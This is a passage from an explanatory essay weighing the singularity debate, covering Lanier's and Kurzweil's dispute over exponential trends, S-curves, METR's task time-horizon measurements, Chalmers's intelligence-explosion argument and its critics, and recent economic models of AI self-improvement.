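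*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in a wider survey of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, but the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people caused it. Among the heaviest users of automation, the review rate fell below 30 per cent, but their rate had been only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

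More code does not necessarily mean more software that people can use. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied more than 100,000 developers for *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). With the most advanced coding tools, coding activity rose by a total of 180 per cent, but the number of projects rose by 50 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent. Each release now involves more than twice as many recorded changes. The economists think people are the bottleneck, because someone still has to decide what to build, test it and put the parts together.

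Lanier thought another twenty or thirty years of mediocre software could lead to a planet of helpdesks, where nearly everyone maintains computers. In biology, for example, he expected each laboratory to build useful programs that could not exchange data with other laboratories' programs, so "sleep-deprived individual human researchers" would have to transfer the information between them.

Lanier's forecast that most people would end up maintaining software has not come true. The world has tens of millions of software developers among more than 3.5 billion workers, and even if technical support staff are several times as numerous, almost all workers do something else. The forecast also assumed that only people could connect programs that do not fit together. A language model can now read two laboratories' data formats and write code to convert one into the other, although a scientist would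 be wise to check the result.

Lanier wrote in *The Gory Antigora* that brittle software would slow down any "hyper-speed takeoff", but that if someone got rid of brittleness, the extreme future he had sketched as a farce would become possible or even normal. He also warned that work on the problem keeps producing promising partial results that turn out to be useless. Trained networks are a partial result, but clearly a useful one. They can tolerate errors that would stop an ordinary program, though they still write code that one wrong character can break.

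## Whether history follows an exponential curve

Lanier and Kurzweil also disagreed about what exponential curves show. In Atlanta, Kurzweil had presented his slides of exponential growth as a "countdown" to the singularity. Lanier accepted in his postscript that some things grow exponentially, but he doubted that history as a whole does. He gave several examples of trends that looked unstoppable but came to nothing.

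### Trends that ended

Lanier wondered whether Kurzweil was choosing points that fitted the curves he wanted to find. A pessimist could do the same with spaceflight by listing Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle, and then the Mars probes that NASA had recently lost. Space exploration would then seem to be declining, and Lanier had heard opponents of NASA's budget argue this, although a count of working satellites would have shown growth.

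He also objected that Kurzweil put unlike things on one line. One slide extended Moore's law back past the silicon chip to mechanical calculators. Another began with the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago, and ended with modern technology. The objection is much stronger against the second slide. Mechanical calculators and chips both do arithmetic, so they can be compared by calculations per dollar, but no similar measure applies to both the first trilobites and the World Wide Web.

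Lanier's best-known example is the dinosaurs. He supposed that they grew through an arms race, in which each increase in one animal's size made it advantageous for others to grow. He joked that a "Kurzweilosaurus" might have predicted descendants tall enough to touch the moon, and later ones as big as the universe. Lanier credited the joke to Mark Twain, who had calculated from the rate at which the Mississippi was shortening that it must once have stuck out over the Gulf of Mexico like a fishing rod. The dinosaurs' race to be big ended, perhaps because of an impact from space, and other evolutionary races followed.

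According to Lanier, *Time* magazine predicted in 1966 that by 2000 nobody in America would work for a living and every citizen would receive $30,000 to $40,000 a year (roughly $160,000 to $210,000 in 2000 dollars). Productivity kept growing exponentially, Lanier wrote, but people went on working. His suggested reasons included the public's rejection of nuclear energy, growing inequality, and laws and habits built around work. This example is more awkward for Kurzweil than the dinosaurs, because it shows that a forecaster can predict a curve correctly and still misjudge how it will affect people's lives.

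Lanier's last example came from his childhood. Americans declared independence in 1776, abolished slavery 89 years later, gave women the vote after another 55 years and passed the Civil Rights Act after another 44. Movements against the Vietnam War and for women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights followed within about a decade. Lanier thought a chart of such events would have shown the circle of empathy expanding towards a singularity in about 1969, when he was nine, and he remembered how depressed people were when it did not come. The chart would have left out setbacks, such as the segregation laws that southern states passed after the Civil War. Lanier still hoped that moral progress follows one smooth rising curve, though he admitted that he wanted to believe this.

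Lanier saw many local exponentials rather than a single curve. Each had its own limit, and they had no common end point. He pictured evolution as a search that now and then finds a small unexplored region, fills it quickly and runs out of room. Exponentials can also cancel each other, as in India, where population growth absorbed the gains from high-yield farming. He thought the hard part was telling when one process would outrun its surroundings for a while, as the internet had.

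Kurzweil replied that one bad forecast in a magazine does not discredit all trends, and that the fate of the dinosaurs does not show that every trend soon dies out. He also described the opposite mistake, which is to underestimate a trend. When biologists proposed to read the whole human genome in fifteen years, sceptics pointed out that a year's work had covered one ten-thousandth of it. But if the amount read each year doubles, the total passes 100 per cent in the fourteenth year. The project began in 1990 and its leaders declared it complete in 2003. Since there are examples for either side, the question is whether there is a reason to expect a particular trend to continue.

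### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil agreed that no single technology improves exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as engineers exhaust its potential. As the limit approaches, they have more reason to look for a replacement, which then follows its own S-curve. By his count, computing had already used five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected flat chips to reach their limits between about 2011 and 2016, and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

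This is a good answer to Lanier, because a series of technologies can go beyond the limits of any one of them. But the sixth technology has only partly arrived. Memory makers now stack cells in hundreds of layers, but processors are still mostly flat, and AI companies have gained much of their computing power by running huge numbers of processors at once.

Kurzweil also thought body size was a poor comparison, because a bigger animal may be worse off than a smaller, more agile one, whereas getting more computation for the same money is always an advantage. That advantage explains why people keep trying to improve computers, but it does not guarantee that they will succeed. Doubling the energy a battery holds would be an advantage too, yet batteries have improved far more slowly than chips.

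He had to explain why transport had stalled, and suggested that communication technology was meeting many of the needs that once required a journey. The later growth in air travel undermines that explanation. Airlines carried about 1.7 billion passengers in 2000 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. Their planes were no faster than those of the 1960s because flying faster costs too much.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that a series of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until there were none left to find. Growth through a succession of new technologies can therefore still have a ceiling. Kurzweil accepted that there must be a ceiling, but placed it long after the singularity.

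The usual equation for an S-curve is the logistic:

*X* = *M* / (1 + e^(−*a*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the time when growth reaches half the ceiling, and *a* sets the steepness. The rate of growth is proportional to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. Early on, nearly all the growth remains, so the curve is almost exponential.

| Share of the ceiling reached | How far the matching exponential is above the S-curve | Further growth possible |
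|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 10% | 11% | 10-fold |
| 25% | 33% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 100% | 2-fold |

With imperfect data, nobody could see the difference in the table's first row, and the difference in the second would be hard to detect. Early data therefore cannot show where the ceiling is. For example, when Modis fitted a logistic curve to twentieth-century population data, he got a ceiling of about 9 billion people, but when he used two thousand years of data, he got 1.75 trillion.

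In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) tried to avoid the problem by looking at the "knee", Kurzweil's word for the stage when growth starts to seem explosive. He estimated that the knee came at between 3 and 28 per cent of the ceiling for world population, American oil production and Moore's law, and concluded that anything at its knee has less than a hundredfold growth left. Kurzweil's trend would bring supercomputers to about 6 × 10^23 calculations a second in 2045, so Modis put their ultimate limit below 10^25, whereas Kurzweil had written of 10^50 and beyond. But Modis also made Kelly's point that no place on an exponential curve is special, so where the knee falls is a matter of judgement. He could place the knee of Moore's law only by assuming when the law would end.

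Modis's dated forecasts did no better than those he criticised. In 2012 he expected three more generations of chips, which would multiply the number of transistors by less than eight. Intel's Poulson processor of that year had 3.1 billion transistors, and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 had 80 billion, though the H100 is a graphics processor, a different kind of chip. He also thought internet use had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of Americans and would settle at about 67 per cent in the European Union. Both figures are now above 90 per cent. Growth will no doubt end at some point, but Modis repeatedly predicted its end too early.

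### Whether evolution speeds up

Lanier had written that evolution has always been very slow. Kurzweil answered with his law of accelerating returns, which implies that evolution inherently speeds up. In his account, the first steps of life took billions of years, the main animal body plans tens of millions, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, the first technology tens of thousands, and the World Wide Web only a few years.

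The trouble with this sequence is that the achievements differ so much in size. The Cambrian animals included most of the major body plans that exist today, while *Homo sapiens* is one species of ape, so it is hardly surprising that it appeared more quickly. The last two steps were fast, but people made them by learning from one another rather than through natural selection.

Lanier prefers Stephen Jay Gould's view that evolution tends towards variety, if it tends towards anything. Gould compared the history of life to a drunk staggering along a pavement with a wall on one side and a gutter on the other. The drunk steps left and right at random, but because he can't pass through the wall, he eventually falls into the gutter. Life likewise began close to the simplest form possible, so its variations could spread only towards greater complexity. Most living things are still bacteria, but the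 maximum complexity of life may rise over time even if evolution never favours complexity.

If Gould is right, evolution does not support the idea of a general drive towards intelligence. That does little to weaken Kurzweil's forecasts about computers, because engineers are deliberately trying to make better machines and can use this year's computers to design next year's.

Kurzweil (2005) wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that 25 years would bring as much progress as a century at the current rate. If the rate rises smoothly, his assumption gives 30 years, not 25. He seems to have applied the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. The larger difficulty is that "progress" has no unit, so nobody can check whether its rate has doubled.

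### Who chose the milestones

Kurzweil's main evidence for a single accelerating history was a chart of great events, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The chart plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, and on logarithmic scales the points form a fairly straight line. In 2000 Lanier had suspected him of choosing points to fit his curves, and in the 2005 book Kurzweil insisted that the trend did not depend on his selection of events. He combined fifteen lists, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. The lists disagreed about dates and about which events mattered, but he thought this only made the line thicker.

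Modis, who had collected the data, was scathing about how Kurzweil used them. Only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer had supplied one without dates, which Modis added himself, and another consisted of Modis's own guesses. The other lists had influenced both. The fifteenth was an average of thirteen of the rest, so it could not independently confirm them. One of the lists counted as independent came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet.

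Kurzweil had argued before this review appeared that the trend survives a change of list. That answers only part of the review's criticism. Without the three weak lists, the remaining twelve would still show roughly the same pattern. Kurzweil also criticised how Modis used the milestones to measure complexity. Modis had assumed that complexity rises as the gaps between milestones shrink, but Kurzweil pointed out that mass extinctions reduced complexity. Modis replied that by the next milestone, life had always become more complex than it was before the extinction.

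But even twelve independent authors could share a bias, because they were all looking back from the present. Suppose a writer who knows recent history best chooses events from 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago. The gaps between them are 800, 400, 200 and 100 years, so history seems to speed up as it approaches her own time. A writer with the same habit in the year 1000 would have found history speeding up as it approached the year 1000. Modis himself raised this possibility after someone told him that Facebook was as important as the internet. He doubted that people a thousand years from now would remember either.

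This bias can't explain all of the apparent acceleration. The fossil record shows that for most of its history life consisted of microbes, and economic historians find that income per person barely grew for millennia before it began to grow quickly in the nineteenth century. Some of the acceleration is therefore real, but the lists measure it poorly.

Charts like Kurzweil's are a poor way to predict the future. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Kevin Drum extended the trend line on Kurzweil's chart to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil rejected this extension, but if he was right to do so, the line cannot be extended to date the singularity either.

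Modis fitted two curves to the milestones, an exponential and a logistic, to predict when new ones would occur. The exponential predicted milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, then one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that. The logistic predicted one in 2033 and another in 2078. Twenty years later, Modis reported in an update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, that none of the exponential's milestones had appeared. That verdict depends on what he counts as a milestone. If the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was one, it came thirteen years after the exponential's first date and eleven years before the logistic's.

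Innovation can appear to decline rather than accelerate when it is measured differently. The physicist Jonathan Huebner, whom Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* calls as kooky as Kurzweil, divided the number of innovations, or of American patents, by the number of people and concluded that innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916. This measure can fall even while the world produces more inventions every year, if the population grows faster.

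### The dates Kurzweil gave in 2001

Kurzweil's dates came mainly from the price of computation. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his later choice of 2045 as an extrapolation from hardware and a guess about how much computation it would take to transform society. His earlier reply to Lanier gave 2020 as the date for thousand-dollar hardware that could emulate a brain and about 2030 for the software.

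The first date has passed, but whether the prediction came true depends on how much computation is needed to match the brain. In his response to Kelly, Kurzweil estimated that it would take between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations a second, and he used the higher figure to be cautious. In September 2020 Nvidia began selling a graphics card, the RTX 3080, for $699. It performed about 3 × 10^13 ordinary calculations a second, so a thousand dollars bought roughly 4 × 10^13. That is less than half of Kurzweil's lowest estimate and less than a two-hundredth of his highest. The card was about four times as fast with the less exact arithmetic that suits neural networks, which just reaches the bottom of his range.

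Other researchers' estimates of the requirement differ by much more than that. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software. Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that copying a brain's workings would take about 10^18 with simplified neurons and 10^22 with electrically detailed ones. Kurzweil used the word "emulate", and on Sandberg and Bostrom's figures he missed by a factor of more than 20,000. His prediction also failed by his own cautious standard and holds only on the most generous reading.

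Kurzweil was more successful at predicting the general trend. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of his 2024 book, reports that computing power had multiplied 20 quadrillion times in 80 years, and says that many of his forecasts about it "landed on dimes". That growth amounts to about 54 doublings, or one every eighteen months, which matches the rate in Lanier's essay rather than the yearly doubling that Kurzweil claimed in 2001.

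Kurzweil did not expect the software until about 2030, and language models may yet supply it without the brain models he expected, depending on what counts as "the software of intelligence". IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* argues that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they are almost impossible to disprove. The hardware forecast is easier to test because it gives a price and a year, so readers need only agree on the threshold.

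### How long a task AI can complete

AI researchers now argue about a curve based on work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, so a model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person an hour.

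In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the time horizon was growing exponentially, but the estimated growth rate depended on the starting point of the measurement. The table shows what each estimate implies for a model that starts with a one-hour horizon.

| Starting year | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 hours | 13 hours |
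| 2023 | 131 days | 7 hours | 48 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 hours | about 300 hours |

The estimates range from 13 hours, which is less than two working days, to 300 hours, which is more than seven working weeks. All three use the same measurements, so the range does not imply dishonesty at METR. A forecaster can reasonably argue for the long record because it contains more data, or for the short one because it reflects current methods.

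Later results favour the faster estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour. A year later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. That growth falls between the second and third rows and far above the first. However, this comparison uses only two models, and in March METR corrected its method, which cut some recent values by up to 20 per cent. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute used a stricter measure, the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. It estimated that this length was doubling every 4.2 months, which is close to the middle row.

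The growth since 2024 fits both men's theories. Kurzweil could say that a new method took over before the old one levelled off, since companies had begun training models to reason at length before they answer. Lanier could say that researchers had found a new area to explore and would exhaust it. The two theories predict different things only when the current methods stop producing gains.

METR has meanwhile run short of tasks long enough to test the most capable models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above that length are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When it has too few, a handful of successes or failures can change the estimate a lot. METR said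 its next measurement, for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, was not robust either, and it had published no newer one by the start of September.

The shape of the curve also depends on the unit of measurement. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) report in *AGI Safety Literature Review* an objection from the computer scientist Toby Walsh that growth can look exponential on one measure of intelligence and ordinary on another. For example, the leading models rose in a roughly straight line on the single scale of capability that Ho and colleagues built, but doubled every few months on METR's scale, which uses hours of work. Neither description is wrong, but hours of work have a practical meaning that points on the other scale lack.

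Longer tasks would let METR follow the curve further, but they take a lot of human work to prepare. A person has to do a task, or at least much of it, before anyone knows how long it takes. Timing a hundred 300-hour tasks, with one person doing each task once, would alone take about 15 years of full-time labour.

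## Whether self-improving machines would cause an explosion

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on any historical trend in technology. Even if technology had not advanced for a thousand years, the argument would apply once somebody built a machine better than people at designing machines. Lanier's dinosaurs and Kurzweil's milestones are therefore irrelevant to it. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers broke the argument into steps, so critics can say which one they reject.

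### Good's argument in steps

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
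3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone can accept the argument and reject all of Kurzweil's dates. Each step also assumes that nothing stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings. A nuclear war or a law against the research might stop them.

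Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, and engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. The second reason fails if evolution needed extraordinary luck. Chalmers admits that the field has a long history of optimistic predictions that failed. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

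Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Human reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it so that it reliably produces geniuses. A perfect copy of a brain would be no cleverer than the original. But if engineers build the first AI by training a learning program, they can probably improve the program or train it for longer. Companies now build their leading models by training, which makes the premise easier to accept than it was in 2010.

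The third premise comes from Good. Suppose people build a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. Since it is better at designing machines, it can build one that they could not, and its successor can do the same. Chalmers saw that this works only if a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption he called the proportionality thesis. If it fails, each generation might improve on the last by smaller and smaller percentages, perhaps 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5. The table compares the two cases, counting the human designers' intelligence as 1.

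| Generations of machines | Every generation gains 10% | The gain halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

In the first case, intelligence passes a hundred times the human level in 49 generations. In the second, it never rises more than about 21 per cent above the human level. Both cases begin with the same step, so seeing one machine build a better successor does not show which case applies.

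Chalmers defended the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the gap in intelligence between them was fairly small, but Turing helped to design the computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. The example shows that a small difference in ability can make a large difference in what someone designs, but not that the same holds for a machine fifty times as intelligent as Turing. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence, though. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument itself, and when a journal published more than two dozen commentaries on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on the thesis.

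### What the argument takes from Lanier's list

Good's scenario needs none of the first five beliefs on Lanier's list as he stated them. Chalmers's version makes clear that the scenario requires engineers to be able to reproduce whatever makes people behave intelligently, but does not require people to be patterns of information. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks that no ordinary computer can do what the brain does, because the brain relies on unusual quantum processes. Chalmers replied that engineers might then build a machine that uses the same processes.

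Like Kurzweil, Chalmers takes the prediction seriously without dismissing conscious experience, and he is sympathetic to the view that consciousness is not physical. His evolutionary argument requires only that natural selection produced human intelligence, not that creative thought also works by natural selection.

Chalmers agreed with Lanier about Moore's law. He wrote that the biggest bottleneck was software, that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that hardware trends were a poor guide to when AI would arrive. Only his separate argument for a "speed explosion" starts from hardware. In that scenario, computers design faster computers, and each doubling of speed halves the time until the next. An intelligence explosion could happen without a speed explosion.

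The conclusion overlaps with the sixth belief Lanier criticizes, that computers will overwhelm people, although the argument does not specify what the machines would do. His doubts about software are his most relevant objection here, because even a brilliant machine might struggle to improve a large, tangled program.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

If "more intelligent than any person" has no meaning, the prediction of an intelligence explosion is incoherent and no experiment could confirm it. Even if the phrase has a meaning, a critic can argue that such a machine, or a long series of them, is improbable. Kevin Kelly made the first kind of objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so minds do not fall on a single scale with people near the top. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which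 most people could not do.

Good's definition survives this objection because his ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at all intellectual activities, so nobody has to decide how much each activity counts. If one athlete beats another at every event, she is the better athlete under any scoring system. Kelly's picture makes the definition harder to satisfy, since a machine that outperforms people at everything except one kind of puzzle would not qualify. His picture is also a problem for the proportionality thesis, because "10 per cent more intelligent" requires a scale as well as a ranking.

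Chalmers tried to make the argument without a general scale of intelligence. He considered any ability that helps a system create other systems with more of that ability, such as programming. If people can build a better programmer than themselves, and each programmer can build a proportionately better one, then programming ability will explode. Other abilities will rise with it if they are correlated with programming, but some that people care about may not be. Chalmers found it more plausible that the capacity to do science would explode than the capacity to be happy.

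The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained, in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's paper defines all three by comparison with people and mice, but those definitions still assume that intelligence can be compared across very different minds. The version of the argument about programming is a better answer, because people can compare programmers by what their programs do.

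Hutter found another difficulty with scales. Suppose perfect chess has a score of 1 and a program's score rises steadily towards it. Its progress looks modest and must soon end. Measuring the program instead by 1 divided by its distance from perfection turns scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000, and this measure goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play. The games are the same on both scales, so a curve that shoots upwards does not by itself show an explosion.

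Hutter's measure of general intelligence runs from zero to one. It averages an agent's success over every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer can run, has the highest possible score. If the measure is taken literally, intelligence cannot grow without limit. But Hutter saw no good reason to think people are near the maximum, and he thought that even close to it, a tiny lead over a rival might decide which of them survived. A better test of an explosion would be its results, such as whether machines complete in a month research that would once have taken years.

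In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that no mind is general and that every mind is specialised for its body and surroundings. He doubted, for example, that a human brain would do well in an octopus's body. He also cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats any other on average across all possible problems.

Yudkowsky replied that the theorem counts every possible world equally, including random ones where nothing could be learned. The real world has regularities, such as the same laws of physics everywhere, and a mind that is good at finding them can use them for many purposes. Human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people have used them to design spacecraft. Yudkowsky is right about the theorem, but Chollet's stronger argument was that much of human intelligence lies outside the brain, in tools, books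 and other people. Turing could not have designed a computer if he had been born ten thousand years earlier. This is reason to doubt that a machine could leap ahead alone. The argument is weaker against machines that learn from most of what people have written and can use the same tools.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person does a year's thinking in under nine hours. Toby Walsh objected in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Hutter raised the same problem in general terms, noting that if two programs always give the same answers but one is quicker, the quicker one is not obviously more intelligent.

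The value of speed depends on what the mind does with the extra time. Many chess programs look further ahead when they have longer to calculate, so they play better on a faster computer. Language models that reason at length before they answer use extra computation in a similar way. More time would not help a dog play chess, because it has no method for choosing moves. Chalmers thought that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion.

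Thinking faster brings another problem if the rest of the world does not speed up too. Hutter pointed out that a faster thinker can then reflect longer on each observation. Eventually, though, it will have drawn every useful conclusion from what it knows and will have to wait for an experiment to finish.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, built a model of this limit. Researchers in the model test one hypothesis at a time, and every test takes equally long. A fraction *r* of the available hypotheses would bring progress. A researcher of intelligence *β* picks the best hypothesis with probability *β* and otherwise picks at random, so the chance of picking a useful one is:

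*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*

If half of the hypotheses are useful, a researcher whose *β* is 0.9 makes progress only 1.7 times as fast as one whose *β* is 0.1, because the second often succeeds by luck. If one in a hundred is useful, the first is 8.3 times as fast. The advantage can never exceed 9, the ratio of the two intelligences. Luuk also simulated a researcher who always chose the best hypothesis. This researcher finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, as they can be on a computer, and in 902 when each test took a hundred times as long, as in a laboratory.

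Waiting is unavoidable in the model because intelligence is assumed to affect only the choice of hypothesis. A cleverer scientist might design one experiment that tests ten hypotheses, or notice that old data already contain the answer. Luuk acknowledges that the limit largely doesn't apply to purely digital work. AI research is in between, since researchers can test a small program in seconds but may need months of computing to train a large model.

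### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

Some critics accept that superintelligence is a coherent idea but think an explosion improbable. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that scientists face a "complexity brake". The more they learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to make the next advance. Allen and Greaves thought engineers could not write human-level software without a deep understanding of human thought, and that this understanding was therefore likely to come slowly.

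Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and appeared not to have read the book he was attacking. He also repeated his argument that the brain's design is much simpler than its wiring. Trained networks have since made that dispute less important, because obstacles to understanding the brain did not hold back AI. Researchers may still face similar obstacles when they try to understand the networks well enough to improve them.

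Walsh argued that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. A great mathematician, for example, may have no idea how to build a better brain. This is a fair criticism of Good, who moved quickly from machines that surpass people to machines that design better machines. But companies can train machines specifically for AI research, as they already do for programming. Walsh also asked why an explosion should start at the human level. Chalmers had already granted that it need not. A machine much less intelligent than people could begin the process if it happened to be good at improving itself.

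Thorstad (2022) argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and other defenders rely on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have estimated that sustaining Moore's law came to require about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another is that enormous increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings.

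The evidence from chess depends on how skill is measured. On the usual rating scale, every additional 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so when the rating rises steadily, the odds grow exponentially. The evidence about chips is harder to dismiss. Chollet made a similar point about science as a whole, which already improves itself because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. He estimated that science had progressed at a roughly constant rate even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially.

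A defender of the explosion can reply that the scientists did not improve. Each generation had to train new people with the same kind of brain, and the supply of people was limited. Machines that did the research could be copied, and their successors would be better researchers. Unlike any earlier technology, they could therefore make research effort grow much faster, but an explosion would still require that effort to grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of the research.

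Bottlenecks can also prevent an explosion. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of a research project a hundred times faster and people do the remaining 10 per cent at their old speed. The whole project goes only about nine times faster, because the human part now takes up nearly all the time. An explosion would require machines to take over that part, or researchers to find a way around it.

### A threshold for acceleration

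In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to calculate whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if the number of researchers and computers stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. They point out that fully automating AI research would not guarantee either, because each discovery might be harder than the last.

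Their condition multiplies three numbers:

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

The parameter *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithms are more efficient when they need less computing to reach a given level of capability. The parameter *e* is the proportional increase in research effort that one more point of AI capability brings. The parameter *c* is the number of points gained from a proportional increase in efficiency. Capability is measured on the scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks.

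Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at about 1, because both efficiency and research effort had been roughly tripling every year, and *c* at about 6.5. On these figures, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points of capability. If each point makes research 15 per cent more productive, those 0.065 points raise research effort by about 1 per cent, which eventually yields another 1 per cent gain in efficiency. The process therefore just sustains itself at 15 per cent, accelerates above that figure and fades below it.

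To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration would have taken roughly a tenfold gain, so a 1 per cent improvement produces only about 0.6 per cent of further improvement. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration, though it seemed to be strengthening.

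The fourfold figure is probably too high, because workers tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. Correcting it would strengthen the conclusion. But the conclusion would be weaker if algorithms were improving faster than assumed. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the same 9 per cent would be enough. If research effort has also grown faster than they assumed, the threshold goes back up. The calculation shows which quantities matter, but the available data cannot determine whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

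The average over sixteen points may also hide a recent rise. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for bottlenecks was not overwhelming. They consider the most uncertain part of the model to be how better AI systems affect the rate of algorithmic progress.

An acceleration could still run out. Suppose two necessary parts of training a model use equal amounts of computing, and AI reduces the amount one of them needs to almost nothing. Training then needs about half as much computing, but further progress on that part will save almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. Better algorithms may also need bigger computers to be useful, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. If so, a fixed supply of computers would eventually halt the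 process.

AI might also get rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. Programs are easy to test, so machines can practise on them endlessly, while it is hard to tell whether a company's strategy was wise. Chalmers worried that gains in one ability might fail to correlate with gains in others in this way. An explosion in that one ability might then have little effect on most of the economy.

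*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the problem to an epidemic. An outbreak grows when its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, exceeds one. The paper defines a similar number for AI research by comparing how strongly AI speeds up its own improvement with how quickly further progress becomes harder. When this number is above one, the effects of small improvements build up from one model to the next, which can begin before anyone notices an acceleration. AI can also improve rapidly while the number is below one, if researchers are very productive for other reasons. A steep rise in capabilities is therefore poor evidence of whether the number is above one.

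### AI systems that do AI research

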